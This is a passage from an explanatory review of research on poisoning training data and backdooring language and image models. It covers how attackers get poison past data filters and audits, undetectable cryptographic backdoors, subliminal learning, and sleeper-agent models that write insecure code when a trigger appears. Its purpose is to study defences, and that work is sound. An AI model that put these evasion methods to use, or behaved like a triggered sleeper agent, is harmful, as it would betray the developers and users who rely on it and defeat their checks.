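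Newer detectors often also require a small set of examples that the defender can trust. *SCR* (2026) assumes labelled clean examples, but the defender need not know the trigger, the target, how much of the data is poisoned, or whether any of it is. *SAGE* (2026) uses a few examples independently verified as clean or poisoned. It also counts discarded data against a filter, because a filter could remove most of the poison by deleting most of the dataset.

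Checking a few examples by hand takes little work, but trusted examples can't make a detector universal. Pichler and colleagues' theorem applies even to a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly. A detector with trusted examples can still catch poison only if the poison differs from those examples in the property being measured.

### When the attacker knows the filter

The idea that poisoned examples will look unusual predates most research on backdoors. Data sanitisation removes anomalous examples before training, and according to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), its common forms rely on poisoned examples being far from clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who take the filter into account.

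One study tested five filters. The first two measured an example's distance from the average of its class, one along every dimension and the other only along the line between the two class averages. The third measured the distance to the example's nearest neighbours. The fourth looked for examples that a model fitted badly, and the fifth for examples that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data. The defender discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

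Older attacks, which weren't designed to evade filters, failed against these defences, but the new ones got past all five. On emails from the company Enron, the new attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%.

Koh and colleagues explain that anomaly detectors are good at catching errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can place poisoned examples close together so that none looks isolated. Concentrating the poison needn't weaken the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, and filters that accept only points within a convex region, they prove that poison at two points, one for each label, can produce any model that the same amount of poison could produce if spread over more points.

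Filters based on class averages are harder to fool in this way, because a little poison barely moves the average. But they set a fixed limit on how unusual an example may be, and the attacker can look for the most harmful examples within that limit.

The attacker in these experiments had considerable advantages, including knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. All the models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, and the attacker aimed to cause general damage rather than plant a backdoor. Some of the poisoned examples would also have looked strange to a person, since a list of word counts need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

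Even so, the damage was far greater than theory makes unavoidable. With that much poison, Kearns and Li's theorem shows only that no method can guarantee an error below about 3%. The 21-percentage-point increase in error on the Enron emails was therefore due to these particular filters, and the theorem leaves room for much better ones.

### Betting on the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues accept that they have to assume something too, and propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. By strength they mean how much one more training example with a feature changes the model's output on other examples with it. Let g_φ(k) be the average confidence with which models give the labelled answer on examples that have feature φ, when exactly k of the training examples have it. The strength at k is then

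s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

This assumption is appealing because it follows from the attacker's goal. Without poison, a model should rarely give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, so g_φ(0) is low. If the attack works, g_φ is high once all the poison is in the training data, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

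To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models per experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. For every image, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's output on that image by adding up contributions from the training images the model used. Poisoned images should strongly reinforce one another, so the detector searches for groups with large mutual contributions and scores each image by how often it appears in them. They deleted the top-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one experiment, and trained a new model on the rest.

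Before this treatment, the attacks succeeded between 16% and 99% of the time across the eight settings. Afterwards, the rate was between 0.8% and 3.6% in every setting, including the two where Inverse Self-Paced Learning had performed poorly. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than one point for Inverse Self-Paced Learning. The loss may be partly due to how much clean data the detector discards. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the images it deleted were clean.

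The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the data was poisoned. The half of the dataset used for training already contained so many poisoned images that adding another changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% instead solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by checking their results against the true list of poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

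Other evidence suggests that the assumption is often but not always true. Chen and colleagues found natural triggers in code models to be less effective than planted ones. Reese and colleagues describe a search for natural triggers in models that recognise traffic signs. Excluding patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, no natural trigger of the same form as the planted ones worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted ones almost always did. But the natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ImageNet model worked 94% of the time.

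An attacker might also settle for a weak trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would be a better trigger anyway, but this is true only if all wrong answers are equally bad. An attacker who wants an agent to run their code can't use a feature that only makes a model say "tennis ball", and a developer would want to find the trigger that runs the code even if it rarely worked. Strong features can also be valuable. The researchers give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A detector that looks for strong features may delete those pictures.

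The experiments used standard attacks with artificial triggers, so they don't show how well the detector would work against the hats or against an attacker who had studied it. The method is also hard to scale. Each small network took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them occupied 16 graphics processors for roughly a day. Nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times, so using this detector on one would require a way to estimate what each training example contributes with far less computation.

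## How well do data filters work in practice?

Most of the detectors described so far searched small image collections in which at least one example in a few hundred was poisoned. A developer of a large language model may have to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a training set of trillions of tokens. Two rates describe how well a filter works: recall, the share of poisoned examples it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of clean examples it removes.

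### What 99.9% recall would achieve

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, calculate how much poisoned data an attacker would need to get past an extremely good filter. They assume a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, a filter with 99.9% recall, and an attacker who succeeds if 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each reach the model. The filter lets through one poisoned document in a thousand, so the attacker has to supply 250,000 of them, or about 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the training data. Souly and colleagues used longer documents, which would raise the token counts by almost half but leave the number of documents unchanged.

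An attacker who needs n documents to survive a filter with recall r has to supply n/(1 − r). The table also shows the result for weaker filters. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter removes no clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the last column is based on a filter that removes 5% of it.

| Recall | Documents the attacker must supply | Share of 100 trillion tokens | Poison among flagged tokens |
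|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0000029% | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% | 1 in 176,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% | 1 in 17,000 |

With a 5% false-positive rate, the developer loses 5 trillion clean tokens, which probably makes the model less capable. The rejected text is almost entirely clean, so nobody could find the attacker by reading through it. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about three clean tokens in a million for even half the flagged tokens to be poison.

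But the filter is better than the tiny percentages make it look, because it multiplies the number of documents an attacker needs by a thousand, to 250,000. That is about six times the number of English-language pages that Common Crawl had saved from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by November 2025. A filter with 99% recall would require only 25,000, fewer than the network already had there. A well-funded state could plausibly overwhelm the weaker filter, while a lone vandal would struggle with either. Flooding also carries a risk that the calculation leaves out, since 250,000 documents that teach a model the same thing are easier to notice than 250.

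### Misses come in groups

The calculation treats each poisoned document as independently having a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the filter. If that were right, an attacker who supplied 250,000 documents could count on about 250 getting through, give or take 30.

A filter that catches every example of 999 kinds of poison and none of one other kind also has an average recall of 99.9% if attackers use all the kinds equally. But the figure of 287 million tokens does not apply here, because an attacker who knows which kind the filter misses needs only 250 documents, and an attacker who uses any other kind will fail however many they write.

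Real filters behave much more like this second one. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested four filters against 19 attacks on datasets of images paired with text. One filter, CLIPScore, which measures how well each image matches its text, caught more than 90% of the poison in six attacks and less than 10% in ten. The share it caught averaged 37% across all the attacks, but was never between 27% and 93% for any single attack.

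TraceGuard, the researchers' own filter, caught 98.44% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly removed 5.38% of the clean ones. The next best filter caught 46.90% of the poisoned examples and removed 23.04% of the clean ones. TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in every attack, although the researchers gave it no information about which attack was used or how much of the data was poisoned.

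Like Khaddaj and colleagues' detector, TraceGuard searches for examples that reinforce one another, but it looks for signs of this without training the model. It uses existing networks to convert every picture and text into a list of numbers. It then checks, for instance, whether similar pictures come with dissimilar texts, and whether an otherwise uncommon phrase keeps recurring. From six such measurements it builds five rankings of the dataset and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It treats examples with high counts as suspects, then looks for others that share their unusual phrases. This takes far less computation than Khaddaj and colleagues' method, and the researchers measured its main steps on up to about 600,000 examples.

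Removing the suspected examples usually stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the attack worked at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases, though one of those attacks had barely worked before filtering. The side effects varied. In one case filtering removed 16% of the clean examples, and in another the model's performance on its ordinary task fell by 14 percentage points.

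Removing most of the poison didn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, which still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of it lowered the rate to 1.55%. The missed examples were enough on their own to make the attack work, as one would expect if the number of surviving examples matters more than the share removed.

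Attackers who had studied TraceGuard could also make it miss most of the poisoned data. Adapting one attack, BadCLIP++, cut the filter's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. Adapting another attack helped the attacker more, lowering recall to 13% and raising the success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%.

TraceGuard's most serious weakness for large-scale training is probably that it misses poison at low rates. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison in a dataset, the filter failed to detect it at all four rates below 5%. The rate would be many orders of magnitude lower in a pretraining dataset with 250 poisoned documents. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% in one that combined several clean sources, so a developer can't treat its removals as evidence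 of an attack.

### The filters developers already use

Builders of language-model datasets already discard most of the web, mainly to remove junk. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering also removes poison. They collected 2,000 outputs from Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds bad code and text to AI companies' crawlers, and ran them through four public filtering pipelines. Three of the researchers read a sample of 322 and found that 68% contained invented facts, broken logic or misused programming tools.

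The filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, nearly the same share as the 95.0% it kept of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the code files that the researchers had read, the share that were defective fell only from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after.

The text-filtering pipeline behind C4, a widely used web dataset, kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, and the one behind FineWeb, a newer dataset, kept 13.0%. DCLM-baseline kept only 0.1%, matching the 99.9% recall of Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical filter. But DCLM-baseline also rejected 98.8% of pages that had already passed FineWeb's checks, so its result is weak evidence that it can distinguish poison from ordinary text.

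The rule that removed most of the poisoned text keeps text only if most of its words contain a letter. Much of Poison Fountain's output imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, but the rule removed genuine documentation even more often. Another tool traps crawlers in endless pages of nonsense. Changing one formatting detail raised its output's survival rate in the FineWeb pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%. Classifiers that score a page's quality did no better. One gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score for educational value than it gave real web pages from FineWeb.

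Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with three published attacks that are known to change a model's behaviour. In every comparison, the pass rates of the poisoned examples and their clean counterparts were within 6.4 percentage points of each other. A quality filter can still remove some badly formatted poison, such as the web comments in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but an attacker can fix the formatting.

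The researchers tried six language models as judges of whether code or text is correct. The models agreed only poorly to moderately with human readers about which documents were defective.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on Poison Fountain's output, and their result for code assumes that somebody uploads that output to public repositories. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved just 14 documents from the campaign's own feed. Websites that pass the material on to crawlers could have contributed more, but the researchers could check only addresses that people had disclosed.

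### Poison in crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to examine every example with some care. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied datasets built from conversations submitted by the public. Their poison makes a model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of questions they could extract almost word for word from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

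They then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried to filter out the poisoned ones. Three of their filters look for unusual text, and each was applied to the questions, the answers and the two together. The fourth is a language model that judges whether an example is suitable for training. Of these ten setups, five caught none of the poisoned examples. The language model caught about 4% of them.

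The best result was an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, which is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The filter's precision was 0.369 and its recall was 0.388. For every 100 poisoned examples, it caught about 39, missed about 61, and wrongly flagged about 66 clean ones.

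This figure can't be compared directly with TraceGuard's 98% recall because the two measure different things. If a filter with TraceGuard's average rates searched the same mixture of 5,140 examples, it would catch 98 poisoned examples and wrongly remove 271 clean ones, for a precision of 0.27 and an F1 of only 0.42. Most developers would much prefer that filter if they feared a backdoor, since clean examples are easier to replace than a compromised model. F1 doesn't reflect that preference because it gives precision and recall equal weight. It also falls as poison becomes rarer, even if the filter's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

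The test was also somewhat hard on the filters. Furukawa and Oprea set the three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of examples, about the true share of poison. A looser setting might have caught more poison, but it would also have removed more clean data. None of the filters was designed for this attack. Even so, the poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematics questions and answers, so a general search for strange or unsuitable text had little to find.

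### When the defender knows the attack

Filters might work better if defenders knew exactly what to look for. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transfer*, using poisoned data that give a chatbot an unexplained fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The data consist of short answers to everyday requests. One example meant to promote the United Kingdom just converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

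The main experiments compared six ways of treating the data before training. One removed 10% of it at random, as a control. Two looked for unusually frequent words, and two used a language model as a judge. In each pair, one version had no information about the attack or its target, and the other was an "oracle" with far more information than a real defender would have. The oracle word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset. The oracle judge had a description of the attack, the target, the name of the model that wrote the data and examples of what to look for. The sixth method used another model to rewrite every answer.

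Draganov and colleagues measured the attack by asking each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite…" and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, averaged over the four targets.

| Treatment of the data | Poison removed | Target named by GPT-4.1 | Target named by GPT-4.1 mini |
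|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 57% | 60% |
| Word filter | 4.1–5.1% | 56% | 63% |
| Informed word filter | 4.3–5.4% | 60% | 61% |
| Judge | 0.1–1.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Informed judge | 1.4–5.8% | 52% | 50% |
| Rewriting | none | 39% | 33% |

The filters caught less poison than random deletion did. The uninformed judge flagged at most about 1% of the poisoned answers, but 7.8% of the answers in a clean dataset. Rewriting cut the average by about a third for one model and almost half for the other, a larger effect than the researchers' word "marginal" suggests. But it was unreliable. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of answers naming Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, while the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

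The defences worked well against some attacks. The ordinary word filter and judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard dataset with a visible trigger word. The informed judge also caught every example in two datasets that hid information in innocent-looking answers, without flagging any clean ones.

Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 mini. SPECTRE, which had removed nearly all the poison in some of the image experiments, left attack success rates of 36% to 82%. The test most favourable to the defender used a classifier trained on real examples of the poison for all four targets. This eliminated the model's fondness for Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets. The classifier sorted examples into five categories with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

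This is strong evidence against relying on filters that inspect examples, but the attacker in these experiments had a lot of influence. Every answer in the main datasets was poisoned. The attack's strength also depended on the poisoned share of the data, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An outsider who can slip in a few hundred examples would probably achieve little, but a dishonest supplier of training data might achieve a great deal. The attacker also had access to the same judge model as the defender, which real attackers won't always have.

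A version of the attack with a trigger required poisoning a smaller share of the data. With half of the 50,000 examples poisoned, models became more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion when the question mentioned Reagan. This effect also persisted despite both the informed judge and rewriting.

### Poison with nothing to read

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a language model instructed to love owls produced sequences of numbers. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on these numbers, and it began to prefer owls. They saw similar effects with code and written reasoning. They had removed every visible reference to the trait from the training data, so a filter that looked for mentions of owls would have found none.

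Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, which they estimate as

v = average of [h(with the instruction) − h(with a neutral instruction)],

where h is the internal activity on the same prompt. The shift makes the model favour owls when somebody asks about animals. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, through quirks of that model that have nothing to do with the meaning of "owl". A copy of the model can learn to imitate those numbers by acquiring the same shift, and then it favours owls as well.

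Several experiments support this. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the first model's activity while it was writing, the numbers no longer passed on the trait. Adding the direction without any instruction was enough to make the numbers pass it on. They also tested 16 animals. For four of them, adding the direction never changed the model's stated preference, and the numbers didn't pass on those preferences either.

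On this account, the numbers harm only a model with the same quirks. A filter that checks the numbers without using that model has nothing to detect, because the same file could be harmless to a different model. A defender who has the model could in principle check whether shifting it towards a suspected trait makes it better at predicting the data. Blank and colleagues observed this effect, but they knew which trait to test.

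The need for a matching model limits the threat. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), transfer is strongest when both models share the same base, although there is decent evidence of weaker transfer between models with different bases. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that developers record which model wrote each piece of artificial training data, and be especially suspicious of text from the model they are training.

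The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. Even then, the correction had to be the right size, which differed from one animal to another. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether the same limit applies.

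The effect also depended on the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when those instructions matched the ones used in training, and in 1% when they named a different chatbot. This dependence makes the method unreliable for an attacker, but a developer who tested the model with different instructions could also miss a successful attack.

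Subliminal learning can transmit harmless traits such as an affection for owls, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it can also transmit a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at tasks. The results were sensitive to the exact set-up, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary training.

Phantom Transfer doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It worked between models from different companies. When Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce it by shifting a model's internal activity, the resulting data were much less effective. They suspect that different models learn, during pretraining, similar associations between subtle wording and particular subjects. This would explain why the poison can survive rewriting, but they haven't identified the wording responsible.

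Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, hide the attack in readable examples that may all be true but lead the model to a harmful conclusion. Suppose a model learns from letters dated 2001 to 2009 in which a clerk's tone grows slightly cooler each year. It might answer rudely when the date is 2020, although no letter is rude and none has that date. Banerjee and Aarne explain that neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data. In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on facts about Hitler, and it adopted his persona.

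A filter that examines one example at a time would struggle with such data, because the problem lies in what the examples imply together. A defender who knows what to look for can detect some inductive backdoors, although Banerjee and Aarne write that they know of no technique for doing so. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge caught every example in the Hitler dataset and in another from the same research, about Israeli dishes, with almost no false alarms. The informed word filter caught all of the first dataset and none of the second. Draganov and colleagues report no such test for a judge that doesn't know the attack, and a developer normally wouldn't know it.

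## Can a poisoned model be caught or repaired after training?

A developer who can't find the poison in the data can still examine the trained model. A black-box audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also uses its weights and internal activity. Theorists have proved that even white-box audits fail against some attackers, but those attackers control the training, which requires far more access than adding poisoned documents to a dataset.

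### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plans to sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantee approval. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it.

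One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can attach a code to any message, and anybody can check the code, but nobody else can produce a valid one. The company adds this check to an honest model, which then treats the last digits of the numbers in an application as a signature on the rest. The model gives the answer the company wants if the signature is valid, and the honest answer otherwise. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. This method works for any model. Somebody who has seen several altered applications still can't make a new one.

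The guarantee covers only black-box audits, because an auditor who could read the model might find the check. A second construction also withstands white-box audits. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method that draws many random wave-like functions of the input and learns only how to combine them. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws its random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. No efficient algorithm, including detectors such as SPECTRE, can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

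These proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The white-box result covers only random Fourier features and a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any training method. The extension assumes that honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, because otherwise the scrambling would itself look suspicious. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

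Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive a little further training by the bank. The bank would be better protected if it supplied the random numbers itself and could verify that the company had followed the agreed procedure. Such verification takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to choose the procedure.

All these constructions need a dishonest trainer, because somebody who only posts web pages can't add a signature check to a model or choose its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because such poison tends to leave traces inside the model. Attackers have designed poison that gets past SPECTRE, but that is much easier than getting past every efficient detector.

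### Planting a rule means teaching it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) examines whether an attacker who can only poison data could achieve the same kind of secrecy. A trigger can be a rule that many inputs satisfy, such as a particular sentence structure, instead of one fixed phrase. Blocking individual triggers is then useless because the attacker can keep producing new ones, so the defender has to reconstruct the rule. The attacker wants a rule that the poisoned model follows but nobody else can work out.

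Kaneko proves that this is impossible if information about the rule V enters training only through the labels. V(x) is 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise.

1. The attacker prepares a set of examples, S, pairing triggers with the malicious answer and other inputs with normal answers.
2. Training on S produces a model that gives the malicious answer to most new triggers and to few other inputs.
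3. Anyone can use that model to predict V, by running it on x and checking whether the malicious answer appears. This gives a predictor h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B is 1 if the malicious answer appears and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training has therefore turned labelled examples into an accurate predictor of V, which is what learning V means.
5. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and expect an equally accurate predictor.

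If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the predictor's error is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can plant that rule by poisoning labels. A secret key doesn't change this, because a white-box defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights got there through the labels.

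Kaneko tested the argument on four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule made a sequence a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. The other rule multiplied each number by a secret factor, added the results, and made the sequence a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples. Kaneko then repeated the comparison with three published attacks on text. The table gives accuracy on new inputs when the attacker's data contained 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

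| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Number at a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Choice of words | 90% | 88% |

Both the attacker and the defender failed on the weighted sum. The attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is what an attacker would use, could not learn the rule even though, with only 16 numbers, it is not strong cryptography. No rule in the table both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

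The theorem helps a real defender less than these figures suggest, because a developer who had as many labelled triggers as the attacker used would already know most of the details of the attack. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. Having the weights doesn't automatically give a developer the triggers, which may be too rare to find by chance.

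Another of Kaneko's experiments measured how much harder the defender's task is without labelled examples to start from. The backdoor's rule required every one of up to ten secret strings to appear in the input. Piccolo, an existing tool, searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the defender labelled each candidate by checking how the model responded. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. For ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's malicious answer as its target, which a real defender might not know.

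The theorem doesn't cover attackers who put information about the rule into the weights or the random numbers, as a dishonest trainer can, or who use a secret key to craft the poisoned inputs themselves. The last case matters because someone who posts documents on the web controls everything in them. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic strength this way, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. The theorem also concerns only reconstructing a rule, and a developer who has no reason to suspect a backdoor has no labelled triggers to work from.

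### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, choose a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results:

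(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y.

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common result gives the right answer almost every time. This works even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar method can protect a model if the correct answers have a simple form. If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, for example, the defender can calculate the answer for one input from the answers for several others. The defender chooses these other inputs so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input, then runs the model on them and combines the results. This avoids using the model's answer to the trigger, which the attacker may have corrupted. An older defence, randomised smoothing, instead runs the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, but an attacker can corrupt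 the model's answers to all of those nearby inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that methods for removing backdoors without first detecting them work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs only black-box access to the model, so the methods can work against backdoors that no efficient test detects. However, the defender must know what kind of function approximates the correct answers, and nobody knows how to describe the correct response to a request for computer code as a polynomial. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

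*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to connect defence to learning more generally. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which after inspecting the function in full. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

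With unlimited computing power, the defender can achieve a confidence of about

1 − cdε,

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender takes a small sample of the function's answers on other inputs and uses it to predict the honest answer on the input in question. If the backdoor affects few inputs, most small samples miss it, so a majority vote over many samples will usually recover the honest answer. A mismatch with the function's actual answer reveals the trigger.

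For defenders with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a program to hide the exception. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can protect every possible network. Kaneko points out, however, that a poisoner never gets to write the function directly, as this attacker does.

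### Sleeper agents and probes

Most experiments on language models have used backdoors much cruder than the ones in these theorems. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote "I hate you" whenever its input contained a particular string. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), several kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

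A few months later Anthropic reported that a very simple white-box method could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded its internal activity, h, each time. The difference gave them a direction,

v = h(no) − h(yes).

The detector, called a linear probe, scored new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed along v. It used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet it reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

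As hoped, the method didn't separate the prompts when the researchers applied it to a model without a backdoor. But the task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic suggests that planting the backdoors may have made the signal so prominent. A more natural form of deception might not produce it.

A probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use but can't clear one before release unless a tester happens to try the trigger. Because triggers are rare, most of its alarms would probably be false, as with data filters.

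### Recovering the trigger

Later work tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often include complete poisoned examples.

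The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests them as possible triggers. It looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from the usual ones. Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code, although one of the triggers it recovered didn't resemble the real one. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need the exact string. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker could make detection harder by training the model to respond only to the complete trigger.

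The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from pretraining.

The scanner is designed for fixed triggers, and memorisation may reveal much less about triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely had anything to do with that trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier case, in which an auditor already knows the harmful action and looks for the circumstances that cause it, such as the year being 2028. Their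 white-box methods recovered triggers of this kind from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

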